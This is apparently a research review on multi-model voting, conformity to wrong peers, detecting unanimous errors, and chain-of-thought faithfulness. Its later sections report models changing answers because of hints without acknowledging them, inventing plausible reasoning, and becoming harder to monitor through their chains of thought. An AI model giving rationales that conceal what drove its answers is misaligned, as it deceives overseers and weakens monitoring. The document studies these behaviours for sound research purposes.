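Arguments can persuade without any majority, even when they are wrong. In another test by Hao and colleagues, each model started with the right answer and saw a wrong one from a single peer. The peer gave its answer in four ways:

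| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general text that didn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible but wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A wrong rationale written for the question was the most persuasive message for all three models. General text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, so some models seem better than others at discounting empty explanations. The researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o was easy to mislead, so the rates would be lower in an ordinary discussion. The rationales were also longer than the other messages, which may explain part of their effect.

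*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measured how peers who are all wrong affect a model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model endorsed false answers 14.2% of the time with no peers, 9.0% after reading only correct responses and 32.6% after reading only wrong ones. Wrong responses had a larger effect than correct ones, but the model was usually right to begin with, so it had less room to improve than to get worse.

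Models that appear to conform may be reacting partly to social pressure and partly to an answer simply being in the prompt, whether or not another model gave it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tests whether an answer still influences a model when the prompt doesn't attribute it to anyone, and finds that most of the effect remains. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) varies the social setting of a vote and concludes that models also yield to social pressure, apart from any information in the other votes.

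Carro and colleagues' results suggest that mixing different models in a panel can weaken the influence of a wrong majority. In panels of three identical judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). In mixed panels of three, they gave up a right answer less often (18.7%) than a wrong one (25.8%). This reversal was statistically clear only in panels of seven, where the mixed figures were 11.1% for right answers and 27.8% for wrong ones.

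Good arguments and majority pressure can also both affect the same discussion. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The models discussed one character at a time, so the researchers could check each step against the solution. Majority pressure tended to stop models from correcting themselves, but sound reasoning was the best predictor of improvement. The link between reasoning and improvement is a correlation, and models that reason well may be more likely to improve for other reasons.

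Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, came closest to separating the two uses of a rationale, improving the writer's own answer and persuading others. After a group of models failed at a task, its members voted on what had caused the failure. The researchers compared votes cast at four points:

- after reading only the record of the task
- after also writing an assessment of what went wrong
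- after reading everyone else's assessment
- after questioning one another

Writing their own assessments made the models better at finding the cause. Sharing those assessments led the models to agree on one cause, often the wrong one, and the questioning that followed didn't restore the lost accuracy.

However, the shared document also listed each model's suspects and highlighted those that more than one model had named, so the models could have followed the most common accusation without being persuaded by the reasons for it. A version of the experiment that shared only the list of suspects would show whether the reasons contributed to the harm.

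## Can the reasons reveal which unanimous answers are wrong?

So far, reasons have revealed only some of the wrong unanimous answers. In the test closest to this question, researchers took medical questions on which eight samples of one model all gave the same answer, and scored how far the eight rationales supported one another. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Searching for contrary evidence and asking the model again worked somewhat better. Methods that combine several rationales can improve accuracy when the answers differ, but they leave unanimous answers unchanged.

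### When every vote is the same

Suppose eight samples all answer 29 to the apples problem. The tally is 8–0, the same as if they had all given the correct answer, 9, so it can't reveal the error. The rationales might, if a reader notices that all eight leave out the 20 apples used for lunch.

Different models sometimes all agree on a wrong answer too. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE all gave the same verdict, which differed from the annotator's, on 8.9% of comparisons. Liu's four models all gave the same wrong answer on 1.4% of GSM8K problems and 4.0% of a set of olympiad problems.

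Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per question from two Qwen3 models, with thinking on and off, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For the smaller model, the rate rose from 38% without thinking to 51% with it on MATH-500, and from 65% to 77% on GPQA. The rate rose in all ten comparisons. Thinking also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so thinking doesn't necessarily produce more unanimous errors. But the errors that remain are harder to detect by counting votes.

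### Eight rationales for one answer

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a system that answers multiple-choice medical questions. The system draws eight samples from Qwen3-8B, each with a rationale. If the samples give different answers, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and has the model answer again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the samples agreed before any search on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong (100 of 746). On the expert-level questions of MedXpertQA, they agreed before any search on 29%, and 79% of those answers were wrong.

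In this study, scores based on the rationales help to decide whether to trust an answer, but they don't change the answer. Every sample includes a rationale, so the study doesn't measure how stating reasons affects accuracy. Because all eight samples come from one model, it also doesn't show how well the method would work on a panel of different models.

Wang and colleagues expected the rationales for a right answer to cite the same medical fact, and those for a shared error to offer different justifications. They measured this in three steps:

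1. A program takes the concluding claims from each rationale. These are up to three of the last five sentences, chosen because they contain words such as "therefore" or "most likely".
2. For each pair of rationales, a language-inference model estimates the probability that the first one's claims imply the second's, and the reverse.
3. The lower of the two probabilities is the pair's score, and the average over all 28 pairs is the score for the question.

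If one rationale implies another with a probability of 0.9, but the second implies the first with a probability of only 0.3, the pair scores 0.3. The average is therefore high only if the rationales imply each other.

The study reports results as *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Counting votes gives exactly 0.5 on unanimous answers because every comparison is a tie.

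| AUROC on MedQA | All questions | Unanimous at once |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the first eight answers | 0.681 | 0.5 |
| Score from the whole record of the discussion | 0.696 | – |
| The same, without the rationale features | 0.682 | – |
| Mutual support among the rationales | – | 0.587 |
| Survival of the answer under contrary evidence | – | 0.642 |
| Mutual support and survival together | – | 0.685 |
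| The model's stated confidence | 0.585 | 0.599 |
| Probability the model gave its own text | 0.400 | 0.680 |

Besides the rationales, the score from the whole record uses features such as how quickly the samples converged. Without the rationale features, it did no better over all questions than the spread of the first eight answers. The rationales therefore account for the score's advantage over simple vote counting on MedQA, but that advantage is only 0.015.

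Mutual support among the rationales only weakly indicated which unanimous answers were wrong. An earlier version, which sorted the claims into groups instead of averaging probabilities, reached 0.578. The test had only 100 wrong answers, so the standard error is about 0.03, and 0.587 is probably better than chance but no better than asking the model how confident it is.

This may be partly because the extracted claims often aren't reasons. In the paper's worked example, the claim is that option C most accurately describes what an antibody does, which only restates the answer. Eight samples that chose C will tend to support that claim even if their reasons differed.

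### When the rationales share the mistake

A more basic problem is that a shared error can come with a shared reason. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a patient develops pneumonia after a week in hospital following a stroke. All eight samples blamed *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, but the right answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*. The samples gave much the same argument, and none considered how long the patient had been in hospital. The researchers had expected the opposite, and a measure of mutual support would probably favour the wrong answer. Liu examined unanimous errors on GPQA and found that different models had likewise made the same assumption.

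Checking the reasoning steps might help reveal which unanimous answers are wrong. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that combines agreement among rationales with checks on whether each step is valid and whether the answer follows from the steps. A near-zero mark on any one of these pulls the whole score towards zero, however strongly the samples agree. A checker from a different model family would do the marking. The paper outlines a test on mathematics problems but has no results yet.

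Rationales that models write after a discussion are probably an even poorer guide. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that after models debated, their rationales contradicted one another less but also shared less content. In the extreme case, a model gave an answer with no reasoning that the researchers could extract. Fewer contradictions therefore don't mean that the models have come to share a reason.

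### Looking for evidence against the answer

In Wang and colleagues' second test, which doesn't use the original rationales, the model writes two to four search queries meant to challenge the unanimous answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then reconsiders each of its eight sampled answers using the documents. It is instructed to weigh the challenge seriously but to change an answer only if the evidence warrants it. The question's score is the share of the eight samples that keep the original answer.

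In the pneumonia case, the queries were about infections caught in hospital, and all eight samples switched to the right answer. Over the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, the majority abandoned 14 of the 100 wrong ones (14.0%) and about 27 of the 646 right ones (4.2%), so about a third of the abandoned answers were wrong. Counting how many samples changed their answers is more informative than looking only at the majority, and gives the AUROC of 0.642.

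The researchers also varied the prompt and the documents to find out what made the samples change:

| What the samples received | Wrong answers abandoned | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge and contrary evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Challenge and unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Contrary evidence with a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The content of the documents clearly mattered, but social pressure from the prompt did not. Other models may change their answers more readily. Llama 3.1 8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones.

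This test adds a median of 114 seconds to the 72 the system already takes on a unanimous question. The probability that the model gave its own text takes less computation and distinguished right from wrong unanimous answers about as well, with an AUROC of 0.680 compared with 0.685 for mutual support and contrary evidence together. Combining all three raised the AUROC to 0.730, so each seems to detect some errors that the others miss.

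Over all MedQA questions, however, text probability had an AUROC of 0.400, which means that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Althoubi found a similar reversal in one Qwen3 model, where a high probability for the answer was associated with right answers when thinking was off and with wrong ones when it was on. Anyone who uses this signal first has to check, on questions with known answers, whether a high probability indicates a right or a wrong answer.

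Another option is to consult a different model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates uncertainty by adding disagreement between models to the disagreement among one model's samples. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this raised accuracy on the 80% of questions rated most certain from 59.5% to 60.2%. The gain is small, but the method doesn't require anyone to interpret the reasons.

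### How much abstaining would help

Wang and colleagues combined mutual support and survival under contrary evidence into a rule for when to abstain. They used half the questions to set a threshold that should, with 95% confidence, keep the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, the rule accepted 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong.

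Scaled to all 746 unanimous answers, the rule would accept about 413, of which 37 would be wrong, and send 333 to a clinician, of which 63 would be wrong. A random selection of 333 answers would include about 45 of the 100 errors, so the signals caught roughly 18 more than chance. The clinician would also have to review about four right answers for each wrong one.

With more questions for setting the threshold, the rule could accept 89% of the unanimous answers at the same limit. This is a modest result because the error rate was already 13.4% without screening. Under a stricter limit of 10%, the rule accepted only 22%, with an error rate of 6.5%.

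An average can also hide specialties with higher error rates. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of all unanimous answers were wrong, as were 19.1% of the unanimous answers that the rule accepted. These figures are rough because the specialty had only 42 questions.

### Merging the reasoning of several models

*Reasoning Consensus* takes three rationales from each of four models and merges matching steps from different models into one graph. Each step's weight is the share of rationales that contain it, multiplied by the average weight of its premises. If eight of the 12 rationales contain a step whose premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The method selects the answer with the greatest weight.

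Averaged over three runs, the method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote of the same rationales, and used 4.1 times as many tokens. The one-point gain mentioned earlier came from one of those runs. The method corrected a wrong vote in 110 cases and overturned a correct one in 91, mostly where the vote was close. On tied votes, it was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for picking one of the tied answers at random.

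A clear majority usually wins under this method too, because when few rationales support an answer, few tend to contain the steps behind it. Other ways of weighting votes have the same limitation. Althoubi tried seven methods that weight answers by signs of confidence. They chose the same answer as a plain vote 98.5% of the time, and none reliably beat it.

When all 12 rationales give the same answer, the graph can only return that answer. Both methods were therefore right on the same 87.4% of the 1,165 unanimous cases and wrong on about 147. The weights might still help identify those errors if wrong answers rest on less widely shared steps. No known study has tested this with different models.

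Widely shared steps can also be wrong. The paper describes a step's support as "corroboration, not verification". In one medical case, six rationales included a step that called a birth defect an omphalocele, although the conclusion correctly named a different defect, gastroschisis.

The graph did make the reasoning easier to follow. Eighteen graduate students each studied six questions and had to find the main reason for the majority's answer and the point where the answers diverged. They did this about equally well from the graph (82%), from the 12 rationales with a vote count (82%) and from a debate transcript (79%). The median time was 3.4 minutes with the graph, 5.1 with the rationales and 4.4 with the transcript. The time saved compared with the rationales was just short of statistically significant, but the students rated the graph as less effort, and that difference was significant.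 The researchers didn't ask them whether the answer was right, so we don't know whether the graph helps people find errors.

### Why an auditor beat the vote

A related method produced larger gains. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges the rationales as a tree that splits wherever they diverge. At each split, a model called the auditor compares the next few steps on each branch and picks the better branch. In one case, most of the agents miscounted the pizzas needed for a party, one by mixing slices from pizzas of different sizes and another by counting an extra guest. The auditor rejected both branches and chose the right answer, which only one agent had given.

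The auditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote across four sets of questions and four systems in which small models work together. Yang and colleagues also tested it on two sets of factual questions, with three agents answering each question. The table separates questions on which the agents agreed from those on which they didn't.

| Accuracy | MuSiQue, agreed | MuSiQue, disagreed | TriviaQA, agreed | TriviaQA, disagreed |
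|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 37.6% | 24.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Judge that reads whole rationales | 37.6% | 25.7% | 77.1% | 41.5% |
| Auditor, prompt only | 37.6% | 28.8% | 77.1% | 46.1% |
| Auditor, trained | 37.6% | 31.9% | 77.1% | 50.7% |

All the gains came from questions on which the agents disagreed. The auditor can only choose among the answers it receives, so it had no effect on MuSiQue's unanimous answers, more than 60% of which were wrong.

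The auditor probably did better than *Reasoning Consensus* partly because it judges whether a step is sound, while the graph mainly counts how many rationales contain it. A wrong step that most rationales share gains weight in the graph, but an auditor can still reject it. Where the comparison takes place also seems to matter, since a judge that read whole rationales improved accuracy only slightly on MuSiQue and lowered it on TriviaQA.

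Training explains another part of the difference. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on splits where they knew which branch led to the right answer, while *Reasoning Consensus* needs no such labels. Training raised the auditor's overall gain from 2.5 points with a prompt alone to 4.4 on MuSiQue, and from 1.1 to 3.5 on TriviaQA.

The auditor's gain also depends on how strong the models are. On GSM8K, the auditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose majority vote was already right at least 92% of the time. The smaller gain is about the same as in *Reasoning Consensus*. Even with weak models, an auditor may be unable to correct most errors. On 83% of the MuSiQue questions that the vote got wrong, none of the three agents had given the right answer.

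## Do stated reasons show how a model reached its decision?

Stated reasons show only part of how a model reached its decision. They often influence the answer, but they can omit something that decided it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and in about 30% of those cases their reasoning did not acknowledge the hint. Written steps are better evidence when a task is too hard for the model to do without them. Matching reasons from several models are weak evidence of how any one of them decided, because models trained on similar text may justify an answer in similar ways.

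### Three claims about a rationale

Suppose a model answers 9 to the apples problem when it writes a rationale and 27 when it doesn't. Someone might draw any of these conclusions:

- Writing the rationale changed the answer.
- The content of the rationale changed the answer.
- The rationale is a true and complete account of what caused the answer.

If a model is less accurate when it answers without stating reasons, this suggests that writing them changed some of its answers. It doesn't show that the content of the reasons mattered, because a reply without reasons also has fewer tokens and a different format.

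All three claims may still be true if average accuracy stays the same. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as many of MedGemma's did. A model might also go through the same steps whether or not it writes them down, in which case its rationale would be accurate even though the model didn't need to write it.

Which claim matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader can find out whether 9 is right by checking the arithmetic, whatever produced it. But if a model screens job applications, checking that its stated reasons make sense won't show whether it took the applicants' ages into account. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent) and utility (whether it helps them do something). In PRIMEAPE, for example, the judges' rationales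 supported wrong verdicts as clearly as right ones.

### Four ways to test a rationale

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the rationale or the question and checking what happens to the answer. Here is how four common tests would work on the apples problem:

| Test | What the researcher does | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the rationale short | Removes "3 + 6 = 9" and asks for the answer | The missing text probably mattered | The model may not have needed the rest |
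| Insert an error | Changes "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 13" and lets the model continue | The model probably used the altered step | The model ignored the error or corrected it |
| Use filler | Replaces the rationale with dots | The content mattered, or the odd text confused the model | The answer didn't depend on the content |
| Add a hint | Adds "a professor believes the answer is 29" to the question | The hint probably mattered, so a rationale that omits it is incomplete | The test gives no information |

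Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the first three tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find the share of the population that owns at least four. In its original chain of thought, it multiplied the two percentages and got the right answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model continued from the altered text and calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, then picked 4.67%.

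The table shows four of the eight sets. The last two columns give the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Gain in accuracy from a chain of thought | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | +15.3 points | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | +1.0 points | 26% | 31% |
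| HellaSwag (text completion) | −4.7 points | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | +0.8 points | 2% | 7% |

A chain of thought improved the model's accuracy about equally on LogiQA and ARC Easy, but the model relied on its written steps far more on LogiQA. On ARC Easy, it nearly always gave the same answer however much of the chain it saw, so the steps probably did not determine the answer.

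Replacing the chain of thought with dots removed the gain in accuracy. When another model reworded the chain without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same. At least in this model, the gain therefore came from the content of the steps, not from extra tokens or information hidden in their exact wording.

After researchers insert an error into a model's stated reasoning, the model may give the same answer as before, either because it ignored the error or because it corrected it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes these cases with a problem in which someone with 5 apples buys 3 more. When the researchers changed the 3 in the reasoning to a 7, a model could ignore the change and still write 8, point out that the problem says 3, or continue with the 7 and get 12. A model that corrects the error has used the text, but a test that counts only changed answers would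 wrongly treat it as having ignored the step.

A model's answer can also depend on text that has nothing to do with its reasons. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted reasoning about one question, such as one on photosynthesis, at the start of a model's thinking about another. Most of the models could recognise such text as irrelevant when asked, but they tended to continue with it when it appeared in their own thinking, and their accuracy fell sharply. The inserted text changed the answer even though it was not a true account of how a model solves, for example, a mathematics problem.

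Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. Still, different kinds of test seem to measure something in common. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) compares tests that alter the written chain of thought with tests that alter the model's parameters. Training models to do better on the first kind also improved their results on the second in 40 of 48 cases, though by widely varying amounts.

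### Reasons that leave out a hint

The best-known evidence against faithfulness comes from experiments that put hints in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning question. Some prompts included a remark that the user thought a particular answer was right but was curious to hear the model's view. The table covers questions where the suggested answer was wrong and the prompt contained no solved examples.

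| Accuracy | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no suggestion | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-3.5, wrong suggestion | 39.5% | 23.3% |
| Claude 1.0, no suggestion | 59.2% | 65.3% |
| Claude 1.0, wrong suggestion | 37.3% | 34.7% |

The user's wrong suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 36.3 points when the model reasoned first and by 17.6 points when it answered directly. Reasoning seems to have helped it produce arguments for the user's answer. With solved examples in the prompt, reasoning first instead raised its accuracy under a wrong suggestion from 35.0% to 51.7%.

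Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed a bias, and only one mentioned it. Besides a user's suggestion, the biases included prompts in which the right answer to every solved example was option A. One question asked whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Claude normally said yes, because shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When the answer to every example was A, and A meant "implausible" in this question, Claude chose A and said that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. The researchers also examined 104 unfaithful explanations given after a user's suggestion, and 15% contained no obvious error that would have alerted a reader.

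Turpin and colleagues also tested the reasons that models *do* give. They wrote ambiguous stories about two people, attached a weak clue to each person, and then swapped the clues. A model that relied on the clues should have switched its answer too, or declined to answer both times. GPT-3.5 did neither on 26.1% of the pairs. In 59.2% of those cases, its answers followed a social stereotype, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the clues it cited from the stories weren't the whole cause of its answers.

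Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to MMLU and GPQA questions and looked at answers that changed because of a hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer rationale isn't necessarily more complete.

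### How often newer models mention the hint

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, most of them newer than the two that Chen and colleagues tested. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered each of 498 questions without a hint.
2. It answered again with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Young kept the cases in which the answer changed to that option.
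4. Claude Sonnet 4 read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases on average, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint mattered almost as much as the model:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
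| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models reported hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to authority or to their own earlier answer. Part of that gap may come from answers that would have changed without the hint. When Young moved the target option to position A without adding a verbal hint, 186 answers changed to it. If 186 of the 650 changes in the earlier-conversation test would also have happened without the hint, and the models therefore had no influence from it to report, the acknowledgement rate for the other 464 would be about 50%.

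DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. The model did not necessarily become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model version may have changed.

The grading method alone can greatly change how faithful a model's stated reasons appear. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applies three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale words gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the same search backed by a panel of three models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the panel's figure was 98.9% and Sonnet's was 68.3%. Both the average rate and the ranking of models are therefore uncertain.

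These figures all describe the full chain of thought, which users of many commercial models never see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the hidden thinking with the visible reply in 10,506 cases. The models acknowledged the hint only in their thinking in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in 11.8%, so someone who read only the replies would have seen no mention of it in about two-thirds of cases. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to explain themselves in the reply. This is a simpler explanation than Young's suggestion that they suppress the information.

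### Must a faithful rationale mention the hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too strict, because a chain can be faithful without naming the hint. The paper takes the chains that failed the hint test, replaces each one with three dots, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model needed the chain to reach its answer, even though the chain left out the hint that influenced that answer.

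The two sides are partly using one word for different claims. A chain that fails the hint test leaves out some of the causes of the answer, but it may still have affected the answer, which is what passing the filler test shows. The Wayne Rooney explanation could be incomplete and still have affected the answer, if the bias changed what Claude wrote and that text then led it to answer "implausible".

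Omitting the hint doesn't matter to an engineer who wants to know whether a step in the chain affected the result, but a similar omission would matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a customer's remark changed a decision.

Tests that use hints also examine models where they have the least need to reason. A model can copy a suggested letter without calculating anything, so the hint can influence its answer without the model having to write about it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a related point about faithfulness tests in general, which mostly use simple question-and-answer tasks and don't separate a model's need to write out its reasoning from its mere tendency to do so.

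### When a model needs the written steps

Korbak and colleagues make the main case for reading a model's chain of thought. One pass through a model's layers allows only a limited number of dependent steps, so a longer series must pass through the written text. They argue that the chain therefore serves as the model's working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can normally read it because models learn from human language.

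When a model needs to write out its steps to solve a hard task, there is reason to expect some of its actual working in the text, which is not the case for a hint question. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that earlier experiments support this argument, because models had to reveal their reasoning when tasks were difficult enough. Lanham and colleagues' results are also consistent with it. Their model depended most on its chain of thought in algebra and logic, where it was least accurate without one. In a separate test on sums, models depended less on their written steps when the sums were easier or the model was larger.

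Even when a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, those steps may not correctly record how it got there. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on school mathematics that a program can check line by line. Correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems. When the researchers swapped the reasoning, accuracy collapsed only on large problems, which suggests that models needed the right steps there but not on smaller ones. A model can write a wrong line and still reach the right answer by correcting the mistake without saying so, which *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes as common in multi-step mathematics.

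Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some relevant reasoning may stay out of the text, that people may not understand everything in it, and that some harmful actions may need little reasoning. They recommend reading chains of thought as one safeguard among several, since a chain that looks harmless isn't strong evidence that the model is safe.

A model's size is a poor guide to whether its chain of thought can be trusted. Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of eight sets of questions. They concluded that larger models tended to be less faithful, probably because they could already answer without the chain. But Young later found almost no relationship between size and acknowledging hints, and *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) concludes that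 larger models follow their steps more. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes evidence that the difficulty of the problem and training for reasoning matter more than size.

Most of the evidence about the newest commercial models comes from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra and said the model could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's chain of thought as harder to monitor than earlier models' chains but still readable and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos models.

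*Monitorability* is how well a reader can use the chain to detect a particular behaviour, so these reports don't directly measure faithfulness. They do affect Korbak and colleagues' argument, because once a model learns to do a task without writing out its steps, those steps are no longer a necessary part of the work. The developers mostly used private tests, and Davies and Bearman warn that outsiders can't easily repeat them or compare one company's results with another's.

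### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for the cause of an answer in the model's internal activity. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal steps that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to an answer. The tracing showed that the model had sometimes invented plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given, which could not be seen from the text alone.

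In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that looked for security flaws in code. They found a pattern in its internal activity that was associated with having written a step identifying a flaw. Blocking this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while blocking random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step corresponded to something inside the model that affected the verdict, but the difference was small and concerns only one step of the reasoning.

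In their other experiment, a monitoring model read chains of thought and correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed. A simple rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the chains contained useful information, let alone that they were faithful.

### Does voting select more faithful reasoning?

Self-consistency picks the most common answer without checking the reasons given for it. If sound reasoning tends to converge on one answer, the vote might still favour chains of reasoning that the model used. It might equally favour an answer that was fixed before the model wrote anything.

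In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested this with four models on 100 GSM8K problems. For each chain of thought, Mehta also asked the model for a direct answer, and counted the chain as faithful if its answer differed from the direct one. The table gives accuracy first, then the share of chains counted as faithful.

| Model | One chain | Vote of 5 | Vote of 20 |
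|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% / 54.0% | 90.0% / 51.0% | 86.0% / 49.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% / 27.0% | 74.3% / 89.1% | 74.3% / 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0% / 44.0% | 99.0% / 47.6% | 98.0% / 54.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% / 26.0% | 86.0% / 21.2% | 83.0% / 21.7% |

Mehta's measure can show only that writing the chain changed the answer. A chain counts as faithful if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and an accurate chain counts as unfaithful if the model also gets the answer right without it. With one chain, DeepSeek was right on 98% of the problems, and its answer differed from its direct answer on 44%, so its direct answers must have been right on 54% to 58%. The 44% "faithfulness" score is therefore close to the ordinary rationale effect, a gain of 40 to 44 points in accuracy.

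The number of samples also shouldn't affect this score, because Mehta scored every chain, not just those that agreed with the winning answer, and the model wrote each one without seeing the others. Drawing 20 chains instead of one should give a more precise estimate of the same share. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini were fairly stable, as expected.

Claude's figure more than tripled with five samples and then fell with 20. Mehta suggests that producing several chains made the model overthink, but chains that the model never saw can't have affected its reasoning. An error in collecting or grading the replies is more likely. For instance, if some requests for a direct answer had failed, the empty replies would have counted as signs of faithfulness because they differed from the reasoned answers. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, so some of Claude's results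 may be missing.

The study therefore shows that voting can raise accuracy without raising this score, as it did for GPT-5.2, but not whether voting selects more faithful reasoning. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the chains that reached the winning answer with those that didn't, preferably by inserting errors into both.

### Answers that only look settled

A researcher can also prompt a model for its current answer at several points in a single chain of reasoning. If the answer stops changing early, the rest of the chain may seem to have played no part in the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that found models kept writing long after they had reached their final answer.

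Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, show why a stable answer can be misleading. They saved complete chains of thought from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500 and only then asked for an answer after every 64 tokens, so the questions couldn't affect the chains. On one problem, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before the chain reached the right answer, 46.

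In 1,477 of 1,500 reasoning chains, the model at some point gave the same answer three times in a row. The first answer repeated this way was right 50.5% of the time, whereas the completed chains were right 90.7% of the time. In 736 chains, the model repeatedly gave an answer that it later abandoned, and 84.2% of those chains ended with the right answer. Much of the later reasoning was therefore useful, at least on competition mathematics.

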